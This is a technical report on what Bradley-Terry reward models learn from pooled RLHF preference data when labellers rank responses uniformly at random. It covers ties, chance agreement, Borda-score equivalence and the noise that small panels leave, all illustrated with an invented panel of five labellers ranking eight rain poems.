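# What pooled preference data yields when labellers rank language model responses uniformly at random

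## Preference data and what "uniformly random rankings" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of several responses to a prompt is better. It is most useful for tasks where a program cannot check whether a response is good, such as writing a poem. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two poems than to write one, so developers collect many such choices from many people, pool them, and train the model towards the responses people tend to prefer.

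Pooling people's choices makes sense if their tastes overlap. The opposite extreme is a prompt on which everyone has an order of preference, but one person's order gives no clue to anyone else's. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, calls this case impartial culture. Training on such a prompt still has an effect, most of which can be worked out with arithmetic.

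### From judgements to a trained model

The process starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. A person called a labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single number, higher for the kind of response that labellers prefer. Then they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, the reference model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses.

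In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Some interfaces for collecting such judgements allow ties, some force a choice, and many ask how much better the winner is. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone reduces the judgement to one chosen and one rejected response, so little of that detail reaches the reward model. When labellers rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A ranking of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

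Few people judge any one prompt. In one of the datasets that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses, most comparisons originally had a single labeller. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs, has four judgements on each, but *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four at random to "simulate typical RLHF data collection". Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons, with ten or more labellers on over 2,500 of the prompts, but even there people choose from a handful of responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF, each labeller sees a small fraction of the alternatives, and few labellers see any given one.

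When several people do judge the same pair, they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts about 39 percent of MultiPref pairs as real disagreements, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Some developers filter such cases. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) collected three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, since that suggested the task was too subjective or that labellers had missed something. With five labellers, though, this filter can never remove a pair for disagreement, even if their scores are unrelated. At least three of the five must be on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side differ by at most two points.

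Whatever the filter, the next step is pooling: developers combine the judgements of many labellers without recording who made which. They then fit the reward model, nearly always with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

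The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The formula uses one reward scale for all labellers and doesn't include who made each choice, so, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the fit treats a conflict between two people as noise around a shared truth.

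### Eight poems about rain

This report uses one example throughout. A prompt asks for a short poem about rain, and a language model writes eight responses, A to H. Five labellers each rank all eight from best to worst, without ties. Each ranking gives a judgement on all 28 pairs of responses, so the five rankings together give 140 pairwise judgements. Most real prompts get far fewer, but this is about the smallest example that can show every effect of interest.

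We can summarise those judgements in several ways. The win rate of poem A against poem B is the share of labellers who prefer A. A poem's Borda score is the number of pairwise wins it collects over all labellers and all rivals. A poem that all five labellers put first would score 35, the maximum, and the average over the eight poems is always 17.5 because their scores sum to 140. Many authors divide by the maximum and report the score as a share. The Borda score will be important later because Bradley-Terry reward models are closely tied to it.

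A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority in head-to-head votes. With five labellers and eight poems, that means at least three votes in each of seven contests. The name comes from Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, who noticed that there may be no such winner. Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, reworks one of his examples. Of sixty voters,

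- 23 rank A over B over C,
- 17 rank B over C over A,
- 2 rank B over A over C,
- 10 rank C over A over B,
- 8 rank C over B over A.

A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, although no single voter's preferences are cyclic. The Borda scores still produce an order, with B first at 69 wins, A second at 58 and C third at 53, even though a majority prefers A to B.

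### What impartial culture assumes

"Uniformly random rankings" means that each labeller independently holds one of the n! strict orderings of the n responses, with all n! equally likely. This assumption is also called impartial culture. Eight poems have 40,320 orderings, so five labellers can return about 10²³ different sets of rankings, all equally likely.

The idea goes back to the same paper by Guilbaud, a French mathematician who wanted to know whether Condorcet's cycle was rare or common. He took three voters and three options. Each voter can rank the options in six ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cases, and in 12 of them the majorities form a cycle. He compared each voter's opinion to the throw of a die, but he did this to count cases, not to describe any real assembly. Monjardet writes in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that English-language authors mostly cited the paper for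 one formula, the share of cycles as the number of voters grows without limit.

Guilbaud also used such a count as a baseline. For three options, he found that cycles occur between 6 and 9 percent of the time, and he argued that if some group had cycles much more often than one time in ten, it would be sensible to look for a specific cause. Social choice theorists still use the assumption as a reference case. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, call it unrealistic. They prove that, for three options and very large samples, no other population yields more cycles unless its own majorities already form a cycle, and they conjecture the same for any number of options. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply the assumption to labellers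 who rank language model responses. They also think it is often unrealistic, but treat it as a natural starting point. Whether the rankings on a given prompt fit the assumption can be tested.

Under this assumption, knowing how four of the five labellers ranked the rain poems doesn't help predict the fifth labeller's ranking. The randomness comes from who happens to be asked, so each labeller may still have ranked carefully. Each is also perfectly consistent, in that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One labeller may have read all eight poems twice, love D, find G unbearable, and give exactly the same order next month. Impartial culture is compatible with any strength of feeling, because rankings don't record it.

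Impartial culture also excludes systematic disagreement over a particular feature, such as rhyme. Suppose four of the poems rhyme. Half the population puts the rhyming poems in the top four places, the other half puts them in the bottom four, and the order within each group of four is random. The population is then evenly split on every pair of poems, but the 40,320 orderings are far from equally likely, because nobody alternates rhymed and unrhymed poems.

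### Three populations with the same win rates

A win rate of one half on every pair can come from quite different populations, and three of them need keeping apart.

In one, people are indifferent and toss a mental coin whenever someone makes them choose. Survey researchers have a word for answers of this kind, non-attitudes, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data contains a fair number of them. They cite a classic study from 1964 in which the political scientist Philip Converse put the same political questions to the same people months apart and, on several issues, got essentially random answers. In their own analysis, removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. (Those labellers were not fair coins, since their inconsistency leaned in particular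 directions.)

In another population people have firm rankings that are unrelated to each other. This is impartial culture, the subject here.

In the last case, people fall into two camps of equal size with exactly opposite rankings. Their disagreement is highly organised, and they split evenly on every pair of poems.

Tsetlin and colleagues use the term "culture of indifference" for any population in which every pairwise majority is a tie. The term is unlucky, because in two of these three populations nobody is indifferent. The differences show up once the same labeller makes more than one judgement:

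| | Coin-tossers | Unrelated firm rankings | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population win rate on every pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Same labeller, same pair, asked again | same answer half the time | same answer | same answer |
| Chance that one labeller's choices among three poems run in a circle | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a labeller who prefers A to B also prefers A to C | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 or 1, depending on the camps' rankings |
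| Vote splits across the 28 pairs, five labellers | differ from pair to pair | differ from pair to pair | the same two blocs on every pair |

The figure of 2/3 comes from consistency alone, even though people's rankings are random. Of the six ways to order A, B and C, three put A above B, and two of those three also put A above C. Picking A over B is therefore a little evidence that a person ranks A high.

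A labeller who tosses a coin for each comparison is unlikely to rank a long list consistently. Twenty-eight independent tosses have 2²⁸ possible outcomes, about 268 million, and only 40,320 of them, about one in 6,660, fit any ranking. If a labeller answers all 28 questions separately and the answers fit a single order, coin-tossing is a poor explanation.

If each labeller judges only one pair, every label is an independent fifty-fifty event in all three populations, so no analysis of the labels can tell them apart. Halpern and colleagues make this point by comparing a population of indifferent people with one split into two opposed camps. They add that two comparisons per labeller can be enough to recover the mix of types, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter result, that identifying hidden types of labeller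 requires rankings of three or more responses. Both results depend on knowing which judgements came from the same person, and pooling discards that information.

### Population and sample

The population is the distribution that labellers come from, and the sample is the m labellers the developers asked. Much confusion about random rankings comes from mixing up the two.

Under impartial culture, all 28 pairs of poems are tied in the population. For each ordering with A above B, there is an equally likely ordering with A and B swapped, so the win rate is exactly one half. Every poem has the same Borda score, half the maximum. There is no Condorcet winner or Condorcet cycle, because both require majorities and no pair has one. A Bradley-Terry model with eight equal rewards fits the population's win rates exactly.

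Unlike the population, the sample has a majority preference for every pair of responses. The margin of a pair is the number of labellers for one response minus the number for the other, and with five labellers it cannot be zero. The closest possible result is three votes to two. Someone who saw only the totals would therefore find 28 verdicts on which rain poem is better. Random rankings cancel out in the population, but not among these five people. Most of the five may prefer C to F even though most people have no such preference. The same distinction between sample and population applies to theorems. Liu and colleagues prove that when labellers rank at random, a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This result concerns the m labellers in the sample, since the population they come from has no cycle.

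In the extreme case, a single labeller's ranking decides all 28 contests unanimously and yields a clear best poem, a clear worst one and no cycles, even if the next labeller would have ranked the poems quite differently. Larger samples pull the win rates towards one half, but even with a thousand labellers, nearly every pair still has a winner, usually by a few dozen votes or fewer.

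## Counting the pairwise votes: ties, margins and apparent agreement

Half of all possible orderings of the poems put A above B, and each labeller picks an ordering uniformly at random, independently of the others. The number of votes for A among m labellers therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin. This distribution explains most of what a developer would see in the raw counts.

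### Exact ties

An even panel can split down the middle. Its m members can vote in 2^m equally likely ways, and in C(m, m/2) of these (the number of ways to choose half the panel) each poem gets half the votes. The probability of an exact tie is therefore

C(m, m/2) / 2^m,

which is 6/16, or 37.5 percent, with four labellers, 24.6 percent with ten and 8.0 percent with a hundred. For larger panels it is very close to √(2/(πm)), so quadrupling the panel halves the chance of a tie. If ten people ranked the eight rain poems, they would tie on about 6.9 of the 28 pairs on average.

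A panel with an odd number of labellers cannot tie, so every pair gets a majority even though the population is evenly split. In the running example, the five labellers produce 28 majorities, of which an average of 17.5 are three votes to two. These narrow majorities are fragile, since removing one labeller at random would leave an average of 10.5 of the 28 pairs tied at two votes each.

Social choice theorists have mostly studied ties for overall first place, whose probability follows a similar square-root rule. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proves that under impartial culture with m voters, the chance of such a tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for plurality voting, which counts only first places, and for the Borda rule, which picks the option with the highest Borda score. The chance of a three-way tie shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m. Under the Copeland rule,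 which scores each option by how many rivals it beats by a majority, the chance of a tie levels off above zero. Copeland scores are small whole numbers however many people vote, so they often remain equal, while Borda scores spread out as the number of voters grows.

These results describe large electorates choosing among a fixed number of options, whereas here five labellers rank eight poems. Under plurality, two or more poems would tie for the most first places about 36 percent of the time. Under the veto rule, where each voter rejects one option and the least rejected wins, a tie is certain, because five labellers leave at least three of the eight poems unrejected. Xia found the same effect in 307 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Only 1.6 percent were tied under Borda, 2.6 percent under Copeland and 4.6 percent under plurality, but 31.3 percent were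 tied under veto, mostly where options outnumbered voters.

### How large the margins are

Each labeller adds +1 or −1 to the margin of A over B, with equal probability and independently of the others, so the margin among m labellers has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √m. Ignoring its sign, the average margin is about 0.8 × √m, or roughly 1.9 votes with five labellers, 8 with a hundred and 25 with a thousand. As a share of the votes, it falls from 37.5 percent to 8 percent and then 2.5 percent.

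As a panel grows, win rates move closer to one half, yet exact ties become rarer. With ten labellers, the margin nearly always lies between −6 and 6. It moves in steps of two, so it has seven likely values, including zero. With a hundred labellers, the likely range is −20 to 20, which contains 21 values. This range is narrower as a percentage of the panel, so win rates are closer to one half, but it includes more values other than zero, so a tie is less likely.

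When labellers share a real preference, the expected margin instead grows in proportion to m. Suppose 60 percent of the population prefers A to B. Each labeller then adds 0.2 votes to A's lead on average. With five labellers, A's expected lead is one vote, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.2 votes from chance alone. With a hundred, the expected lead is 20 votes against a standard deviation of about 10, and with a thousand it is 200 against about 32.

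*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many judgements a developer needs. If the population win rate differs from one half by δ, about 2.63/δ² judgements give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A 60 percent win rate requires 263 judgements and a 56 percent win rate about 730, and few pairs of responses receive that many.

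### The agreement that chance produces

When three labellers judge each pair of responses and must choose one, they will agree with the majority 75 percent of the time on average, even if their rankings are unrelated. The majority always has at least two of the three votes. Random votes split three to nil a quarter of the time and two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 66.7 = 75 percent. A reported agreement rate of 75 percent is therefore not evidence of shared taste in this setup.

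The same calculation for other panels gives the following averages under impartial culture:

| Labellers | Chance of a tie on one pair | Tied pairs out of 28 | Margin in votes | Majority share | Unanimous pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 | 1.0 | 75% | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 75% | 7 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 10.5 | 1.5 | 68.75% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 68.75% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 24.6% | 6.9 | 2.5 | 62.3% | 0.05 |
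| 100 | 8.0% | 2.2 | 8.0 | 54.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.7 | 25.2 | 51.3% | 0 |

Five labellers are unanimous on an average of 1.75 of the 28 pairs and split four to one on another 8.75. A reader of the results would therefore find about ten pairs on which at least four of the five agree, and could easily mistake them for pairs with a clearly better response.

The majority share is so high because the developer compares each labeller with a majority that includes the labeller's own vote. For any one of the five labellers, the other four split evenly in 37.5 percent of cases, and that labeller's vote then decides the majority. In the remaining 62.5 percent of cases, the labeller agrees with the others' majority half the time. The probability that a labeller sides with the majority is therefore 0.375 + 0.625/2 = 0.6875.

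A majority share means little unless the reader knows the size of the panel. A hundred labellers with a real 60–40 preference would have a majority share of about 60 percent, well below the 75 percent that three labellers average by chance. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing labellers two at a time, because under impartial culture two labellers agree on a pair of responses half the time, whatever the size of the panel.

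Keeping only the three closest labels, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3, can raise apparent agreement much further. With five labellers, there are always three scores on the same side of zero, and these are never further apart than three scores that straddle it. If all five scored at random, the three remaining labels would nearly always agree on the winner, whereas three unfiltered random labels would do so only a quarter of the time. Agreement among the remaining labels is therefore not evidence of shared taste, though the filter may well remove careless answers.

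### Twenty-eight votes from one ranking

Votes on different pairs are not independent when they come from the same ranking. A labeller prefers A to both B and C with probability 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to be ranked best. If the votes were independent, both would favour A with probability 1/4. Counting a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0, each vote has variance 1/4 and the two votes have covariance 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so their correlation is 1/3. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same covariances for any number of candidates.

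The sign of the correlation between two pairwise votes depends on how the pairs overlap. "A beats B" and "B beats C" have a correlation of −1/3, since a labeller who puts B below A has probably ranked B rather low. Pairs with no poem in common, such as A against B and C against D, are independent. Because labellers rank independently, the whole panel's margins have the same correlations, however many labellers there are.

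The averages in the table are still right, since averages add up whether or not the votes are independent, but dependence changes how much the counts vary from one panel to the next. Five labellers agree unanimously on 1.75 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with 1.3 if the pairs were independent. Unanimous pairs tend to cluster because a poem that all five labellers happen to rank near the top will beat several rivals unanimously. In a single ranking, a given poem wins all seven of its contests one time in eight, compared with one time in 128 if each contest were a separate coin toss. This dependence also spreads out the Borda scores and any rewards fitted to the votes.

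For the same reason, 140 votes from five rankings are weaker evidence than 140 votes from 140 people. A ranking of eight poems is one of 40,320 possible orders, so it carries about as much information as 15 coin tosses, even though it yields 28 votes. A developer who splits rankings into pairs and treats the pairs as independent will be too confident in any pattern they find.

### Ways of recording a tie

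"Tie" can mean that a panel's votes split evenly, or that one labeller has no preference between two responses. Under impartial culture every labeller has a strict ranking, so only the first kind occurs. A panel of four splits evenly on an average of 10.5 pairs, but no labeller would call any of them a tie. In real data, individual ties are common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30 to 40 percent of votes were draws in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

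One option is to offer a tie label and keep those votes in the data. This preserves the most information, but what a tie means depends on the label's wording. Chatbot Arena has had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed the same. Anyone who merged the two buttons would have seen a growing share of draws and might have concluded that the models were converging.

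A tie may depend more on the question than on the answers. Tang and colleagues found that ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest queries and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly depended on how close the two models' overall ratings were. This fits the idea that two models of very different ability can both get an easy question right. It also suggests that labellers would seldom choose a tie on a prompt for a poem about rain, where their tastes may be strong.

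Developers can count a tie as half a win for each side. Chatbot Arena's rating update did this by processing a draw as one win and one loss, which pulls the two ratings together. When Tang and colleagues skipped the update for draws, four rating systems predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5 to 3 percent on average. If a panel splits five to five, though, half a win each accurately describes the votes.

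Many interfaces have no tie button, so labellers must choose. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that a labeller who sees no difference picks either response with equal probability. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data underestimates real preferences. In their model, if equally good responses would tie half the time, a true reward gap of 1 is estimated as about 0.77. A gap of zero stays at zero, so when labellers share no preference, forced choices add votes that nobody holds firmly but do not bias the result.

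There is some evidence that weak choices are unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6 percent where they had called it "slightly better". Unstable choices can still be biased, however. The inconsistent labellers whom Ghafouri and colleagues studied leaned in particular directions, and such a bias would look like a shared preference.

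Developers can also break ties by tossing a coin. With ten labellers and eight poems, this would decide about seven of the 28 pairs. An eleventh labeller would also break every tie, and those choices would be consistent because they come from a single ranking, whereas separate coin tosses can contradict each other.

The remaining option is to discard tied pairs. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses at one stage of training, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The number of pairs discarded depends on what counts as a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averaged the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded the result, and 22 percent of the samples came out at zero in cases where labellers disagreed.

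Under impartial culture, discarding tied votes makes labellers appear to agree more than they do. With four labellers, the average majority share rises from 68.75 to 80 percent. With two, it rises from 75 to 100 percent, because the only pairs left are those on which both happened to agree. Lee found a similar effect in comparisons between models. Ties were most common where margins were small, and counting them instead of dropping them lowered the estimated margins and raised the number of judgements needed to detect a difference. Lee therefore drops ties in his main analysis, as a deliberate best case.

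How ties are handled affects training in some settings but not in others. Chen, Yang and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When they added nearly tied pairs and labelled a winner in each, translation and summarisation got worse, although the models stayed closer to the reference model. Adding the same pairs with an explicit tie label avoided the loss in quality. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them one half when training world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. It found only small differences, and neither method was consistently better.

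## Fitting a Borda-style reward model to random rankings

A reward model replaces the results of 28 pairwise contests with eight numbers, one per poem. When labellers disagree, eight numbers usually can't reproduce all 28 results, so the fit can only approximate them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, as an old voting rule does. The response with the most pairwise wins gets the highest reward, and responses with equal scores get equal rewards.

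### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the win rates are those of the population, and that labellers compare every pair equally often. It also assumes that each response has its own reward, which the fit can change without changing any other. The fit includes a penalty on large rewards, λ/2 times the sum of their squares, which guarantees a single finite solution. The theorem also holds without the penalty whenever a finite solution exists.

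Fitting means minimising a loss. For each vote, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. At the minimum, a small change to any one reward makes no difference to the total. Leaving the penalty aside, this gives one equation for each response A:

sum over rivals B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over rivals B of A's win rate against B,

where σ is the logistic function. The left side is the number of contests that the model predicts A will win, and the right side is the number it actually wins, per labeller. The fitted model therefore gets every response's total right, even if it gets individual contests wrong.

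To get the ranking, we add one half to both sides for an imaginary contest of A against itself. The left side is then the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with a larger total on the right must have a larger reward. The penalty adds λr(A) to the left side, which also increases with the reward, so the result still holds.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and the theorem in nearly its present form to Anderson and colleagues in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. They also show that, among voting rules that award points by rank, Borda is the only one whose result depends only on pairwise win rates, which are all that pooled comparisons provide.

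An experiment on artificial data checked the theorem. Options were numbers between 0 and 1, and everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half at zero. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops to about one half, because half the people put those options at the bottom. The fitted rewards followed the Borda score.

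The result does not require unlimited data. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove a version for a finite set of votes that requires only the same number of votes on each pair. Five full rankings of the rain poems meet that requirement, so the rewards fitted to them follow the sample's Borda scores. The other conditions matter more in practice. If labellers compare some pairs more often than others, a response's score depends partly on which responses it was compared with. A real reward model is also a neural network that scores all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this sharing can make a model rank a response below one that every labeller liked less.

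### A constant reward for the population

Under impartial culture, all eight poems have the same Borda score in the population, so by the theorem the ideal reward model for the rain prompt gives them all the same reward. The penalty sets that reward to zero.

We can also see this without the theorem. Suppose the model has a reward gap of d between two poems on which the population is evenly split. Its average loss on that pair is

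ln 2 + ln cosh(d/2),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which equals 1 at zero and is larger everywhere else. The loss is smallest when d is zero, and the minimum is ln 2, or about 0.693. This is the loss of a model that gives every vote a fifty-fifty chance. The argument works for each pair separately, so it doesn't matter which pairs labellers compare or how often. Nor does sharing parameters do any harm, provided the network can output a constant.

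Responses can differ in value even when the reward is constant. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, everyone values one option at 0, while half the people value a second option at 3 and the other half value it at −1. Votes split evenly, although the second option is worth 1 on average. If the two halves instead valued it at 1 and −3, the votes would be the same but its average value would be −1. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish these populations.

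### How much noise a finite panel leaves

With five labellers, the Borda scores will almost never be equal, so the rewards will differ too. A short calculation gives the size of the differences.

A labeller who ranks n responses uniformly at random is equally likely to put a given response in any of the n places, so its number of wins is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. The mean is (n − 1)/2 and the variance is (n² − 1)/12. For eight poems, the mean is 3.5 wins and the variance is 5.25. With five labellers ranking independently, a poem's total has a mean of 17.5 wins and a variance of 26.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.1.

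The next step converts wins into rewards. For small gaps the logistic function is nearly a straight line, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Only gaps matter, so we can choose rewards that add up to zero. The number of contests that the model predicts A will win is then (n − 1)/2 + n·r(A)/4 per labeller. Setting this equal to A's actual wins per labeller gives

r(A) ≈ 4 × (wins − expected wins) / (mn).

To get the variance of the reward, multiply the variance of the wins by the square of 4/(mn):

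16/(m²n²) × m(n² − 1)/12 = (4/3)(1 − 1/n²)/m.

For the rain poems, this variance is 0.2625, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.51. The average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the eight poems is then about 1.6. With a gap of that size, the model predicts that 83 percent of people will prefer the highest-scoring poem to the lowest-scoring one, when the true figure is 50 percent. The error is smaller for a typical pair, where the average gap is about 0.6 and the prediction is about 65 percent.

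The number of responses, n, hardly matters in this formula. As n grows, the factor 1 − 1/n² approaches 1 and the variance levels off at 4/(3m), even though the number of votes keeps growing. Five people ranking twenty responses give 950 votes, nearly seven times the 140 they give when ranking eight.

Independent labels behave quite differently. Suppose that labellers toss a fair coin for every comparison, with m votes on each pair as before. Each of a response's m(n − 1) contests now contributes a variance of 1/4, and the variance of the reward becomes 4(n − 1)/(mn²). This shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. With five votes on each pair, the standard deviations are:

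| Responses | Votes in total | Full random rankings | Independent coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 140 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 600 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 10,080 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Adding rival poems averages out the noise when each vote is an independent coin flip, but not when the votes come from rankings. Someone who puts D near the top of eight poems would probably put it near the top of 64, so the additional votes repeat an opinion already in the data. Only adding labellers reduces this noise, and it does so slowly. Bringing the standard deviation for eight poems down to 0.1 takes about 131 labellers.

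A developer who applied the coin-flip formula to full rankings would expect a standard deviation of 0.30 but find 0.51, and might mistake the excess for a shared preference.

The penalty on large rewards helps a little. If the loss for each pair uses the panel's win rates, a penalty of strength λ multiplies every approximate reward by n/(n + 4λ), where n is the number of poems. With eight poems and λ = 2, this halves the gaps between rewards. The penalty doesn't change the order of the poems, and it would shrink the effect of a real shared preference just as much.

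### One panel worked in full

Suppose the five labellers return these rankings, from best to worst:

- Labeller 1: D, A, F, C, H, B, E, G
- Labeller 2: C, H, D, B, A, E, G, F
- Labeller 3: H, E, A, D, C, G, B, F
- Labeller 4: B, G, D, F, A, C, H, E
- Labeller 5: A, F, H, D, E, C, G, B

The rankings are invented, but their Borda scores are about as spread out as those of a typical random panel. Poem D gets 7 wins from labeller 1, 5 from labeller 2, and 4, 5 and 4 from the other three, for a total of 25. With m = 5 and n = 8, the approximate reward is the number of wins minus 17.5, all divided by ten. The last column gives the exact Bradley-Terry fit without a penalty.

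| Poem | Wins out of 35 | Approximate reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| A | 24 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| H | 22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| F | 15 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| B | 14 | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| E | 12 | −0.55 | −0.61 |
| G | 10 | −0.75 | −0.86 |

The approximate rewards have a standard deviation of 0.53, close to the 0.51 that the formula predicts. The exact rewards are a little over a tenth larger, because the logistic curve flattens away from zero and the fit needs larger gaps between rewards to compensate. The gap between D and G is 1.71, so the model predicts that 85 percent of people prefer D to G, although only half of the population does.

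The fitted model matches total wins but not the results of individual contests, as the results for D show. D's predicted win rates are 53 percent against A, 59 against H, 69 against C, 76 against F, 78 against B, 81 against E and 85 against G. These add up to 5.0 wins per labeller, matching D's actual total. But D's actual win rates were 60 percent against A, 40 against H and 80 against each of the other five. Three of the five labellers preferred H to D, but the model still ranks D above H because D did better against the other responses.

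These rewards alone give no sign that anything is wrong. The model even appears well calibrated, since it gives the poem it favours a 68 percent chance on average and the panel's votes agree with it 67 percent of the time. However, those are the same votes that were used to fit the rewards.

### Testing the rewards on new labellers

The simplest test is to ask five other people. If the two panels' rankings are unrelated, the second panel will have the same top poem as the first about one time in eight, and D will be no more likely than G to come first.

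A developer with enough labellers can set some aside before fitting and test the rewards on their votes. The rewards from the five rankings above have an average loss of 0.61 on the votes they were fitted to. On the votes of new labellers, the expected loss is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts fifty-fifty. Accuracy falls from 67 percent to an expected 50 percent. Loss is the more informative measure because it shows that the model is overconfident as well as uninformative. The extra loss on a pair is roughly d²/8, where d is the gap between the two rewards, so large gaps add the most loss.

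For this test to work, the developer must set aside all of a person's votes, not individual votes. Suppose they instead remove one of labeller 3's 28 votes at random, fit the rewards to the remaining data, including labeller 3's other 27 votes, and predict the missing one. Someone who prefers H to B has probably also preferred H to several other poems, and those wins have already raised H's reward. For random rankings of eight poems by five people, this leak alone produces an accuracy of about 61 percent. Pooling makes the mistake easy to make because it discards which votes came from the same person.

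### One label per pair

With only one vote on each pair, the reward model may have no finite best fit. If one labeller compares responses A and B to a single prompt and picks A, the loss is −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)). This loss is about 0.007 when the reward gap is 5 and about 0.00005 when it is 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

With a penalty the gap is finite, but its size depends more on the developer's choice of λ than on anything the labeller did. At λ = 0.1 the fitted gap is about 2.1, a win probability of 89 percent. At λ = 0.01 it is about 3.9, or 98 percent. The labeller may have had a strong opinion or hardly any, and the next labeller might well have picked B. Short training has a similar effect, since rewards can grow only so far in a limited number of steps. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward models for only one or two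 passes over the data.

Adding more responses doesn't always prevent infinite rewards. The rewards are infinite whenever the responses can be split into two groups so that every vote between them goes to the same group. A single full ranking always has this property, because its top response wins every vote. This case is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues quote a 2022 description of OpenAI's data collection in which labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time.

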